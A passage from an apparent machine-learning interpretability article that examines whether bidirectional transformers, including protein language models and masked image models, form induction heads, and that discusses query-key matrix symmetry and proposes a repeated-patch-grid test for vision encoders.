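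In another test, one earlier passage matched only the context to the left of the gap and supported answer A, while another matched only the context to the right and supported B. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Removing the head that reads to the left shifted the prediction towards B, and removing the head that reads to the right shifted it towards A.

In an image, a gap also has neighbours above and below, which would make the match more precise. Suppose each of 196 patches shows one of 50 patterns at random. About four patches will have a given pattern on their left, but the chance that at least one patch has a given pattern on its left and a second given pattern on its right is about 8%. Two neighbours are therefore usually enough to identify the source.

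Catruna and Radoi's models are very small and have no MLPs, but protein language models provide evidence from larger networks. These are bidirectional transformers that learn to restore hidden amino acids, the units that make up proteins. Natural proteins often contain repeated segments.

Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025), in *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, joined an amino acid sequence to a copy of itself and hid one position at a time. The transformer ESM2 predicted every hidden amino acid with near certainty, even when the sequence was random. Also hiding the same position in the other copy made the prediction uncertain again, but hiding a different position did not. When they changed the amino acid at the matching position, the prediction usually changed with it.

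This behaviour alone doesn't prove that a network has induction heads. Kantroo and colleagues also tested a convolutional protein model, which has no attention, and its predictions became equally confident for segments shorter than about 70 amino acids. They caution that the circuits in bidirectional networks may differ from ordinary induction heads.

Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, looked for the circuit in two newer protein transformers. They replaced one copy of a repeat with similar but different amino acids and estimated how much each component's response to the change affected the prediction. They then grouped the attention heads that mattered by their behaviour:

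| | ESM-3 | ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
| All attention heads | 1,152 | 648 |
| Heads consistently in the circuit | 149 | 102 |
| Heads that attend at a fixed offset | 99 | 62 |
| Heads biased towards certain amino acids | 43 | 28 |
| Induction heads | 7 | 12 |

The induction heads attended from the hidden position to the matching position in the other copy, and were the first heads to promote the correct amino acid. The offset heads contributed little directly to the output. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the offset heads help earlier, by building the context that the induction heads match.

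The models also handled inexact repeats. ESM-3 restored 99.0% of hidden amino acids in identical repeats from natural proteins, and 79.0% when up to half of the positions differed between the copies and one next to the hidden amino acid had changed. The circuit for inexact repeats contained most of the circuit for exact ones, along with MLP units that respond to groups of amino acids that often replace one another in evolution. An image encoder might similarly match non-identical patches by texture or object part.

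### Symmetric queries and keys

Bidirectional training may also have a detectable effect on the weights of an attention layer. A head scores how strongly token $i$ attends to token $j$ with the product $x_i^\top W x_j$, where $W$ combines the query and key matrices. If $W$ is symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns leaves it unchanged, then the score from $i$ to $j$ equals the score from $j$ to $i$.

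Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, derive why training should affect this symmetry. When token $j$ helps to predict token $i$, training adds a multiple of $x_i x_j^\top$ to $W$. With bidirectional training, $i$ also helps to predict $j$, so the pair contributes

$$\beta_{ij}\, x_i x_j^\top + \beta_{ji}\, x_j x_i^\top$$

where each $\beta$ depends on how much one token affects the error in predicting the other. If the two are about equal, this sum is about symmetric. In causal training, only one of the two terms appears for each pair.

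Saponati and colleagues then measured trained models with a score that is 1 for a symmetric matrix, 0 on average for a large random one, and −1 if swapping rows and columns reverses every sign. The medians across layers were 0.51 for BERT-base, which is bidirectional, 0.15 for GPT-2 and 0.00 for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3. The BEiT vision models scored between 0.26 and 0.40, and they report that the difference between bidirectional and causal training also holds for other vision and audio models. The separation isn't perfect, since the bidirectional ModernBERT-base scored only 0.18.

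The derivation assumes that the model is trained to predict tokens from one another, as BEiT is. It doesn't cover CLIP's image encoder or a ViT trained on class labels, because their patches have no prediction targets. Those networks may also have symmetric matrices, but the derivation gives no reason to expect them.

We can connect symmetry to induction by using the two-part vectors $(c, n)$ from before. The usual induction head compares one token's own content with another's record of its neighbour. The head that fills a gap compares two records of neighbours:

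$$W_{\text{causal}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{gap}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & I \end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix has a symmetry score of 0 and the second has a score of 1. Catruna and Radoi's measurements fit the second form. The largest part of each induction head's attention score came from the same first-layer head acting on both the query and the key.

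However, a high symmetry score isn't evidence of induction, because a head whose patches attend to similar patches can also have a symmetric matrix. An offset head is hard to build with a symmetric matrix. For example, if each patch attends to its left neighbour, patch 5 must give patch 4 a high score while patch 4 gives patch 5 a low one. Saponati and colleagues' scores describe whole layers, so they can't distinguish these kinds of head.

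### A test with repeated patch grids

No published study appears to have tested an image encoder for induction heads the way researchers test language models. The question is still open, because existing surveys of attention could easily have missed such heads. Averaging blurs the attention maps, and there may be very few induction heads to find. At the rate found in the two protein models, a ViT-B/16 would have only one to three among its 144 heads.

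A direct test could use a grid of unrelated patches, cut from many photographs, in which one block of patches appears twice. The displacement $\Delta$ between the two copies would have to vary from image to image. If the right half of a 14-column grid always repeated the left half, a head that attends seven columns to the left would pass without matching patches by their content.

For each head, one would then measure how much attention goes from a patch $p$ in one copy to a chosen place in the other:

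$$I(d) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Big(A_{p,\;p+\Delta+d} - A^{\text{control}}_{p,\;p+\Delta+d}\Big)$$

$P$ is the set of patches tested, and the control grid has new patches in place of the second copy. The step $d$ selects either the matching patch itself, with $d = 0$, or one of its neighbours. What a high score means depends on whether $p$ is visible:

| Step $d$ | Patch $p$ visible | Patch $p$ hidden |
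|---|---|---|
| 0 (matching patch) | the head compares content, which needs only one layer | the head matches by neighbours, as in masked text models |
| one patch to the right | the head reads what followed the match, as in causal text models | the head reads a neighbour of the source |

In a masked-image model, a hidden patch with $d = 0$ is the most informative case, because its own content can't produce the match and the network must use the surrounding patches. If a head with a high score there forms a circuit with the offset heads in earlier blocks, removing those offset heads should eliminate its high score. For visible patches, one would need to measure all eight neighbouring directions, because a network may favour some of them. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) found almost no heads that copied backwards in causal language models, even after they added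 reversed sequences to the training data.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts a head as an induction head if its score exceeds 0.3. Attention spread evenly over 197 tokens would give each about 0.005, so the same threshold would be strict for images. It could also miss heads that send most of their attention to a sink and use the rest for matching. Comparing each head with the control grid would be more sensitive than a fixed threshold.

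Attention to the matching patch would show only that a head finds the match, not that it copies the content. To test copying, one could replace the matching patch with a different one, as Kantroo and colleagues did with amino acids, and check whether the prediction for the hidden patch changes to match the replacement. BEiT makes predictions for hidden patches, so these would show whether copying occurs. CLIP's image encoder makes no such predictions, so one would have to check whether the hidden patch's token becomes more like the replacement's token.

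The last step is to replace the candidate heads' outputs with their averages on control grids, and to compare the damage with the effect of removing the same number of random heads in the same layers. This test is necessary because a strong signal from a head doesn't mean that the model depends on it. Sabry and Belz found that adding repeated snippets to the training text made induction heads more active, but removing the most active 2% in each layer did the most relative harm to models trained on natural text alone. With an image encoder, one should also repeat the removal on ordinary photographs, because a head that is essential for artificial grids could be irrelevant to classification.

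A negative result would also need a check, because grids of unrelated patches look nothing like photographs, and heads that match repeated windows in a real building might not respond to them. One could train a small vision transformer to fill in repeated grids, where copying is the only way to succeed, and confirm that the score detects the heads this model learns. If BEiT or DINOv2 then scored near zero on both artificial grids and photographs with real repeats, that would be good evidence that they lack induction heads.
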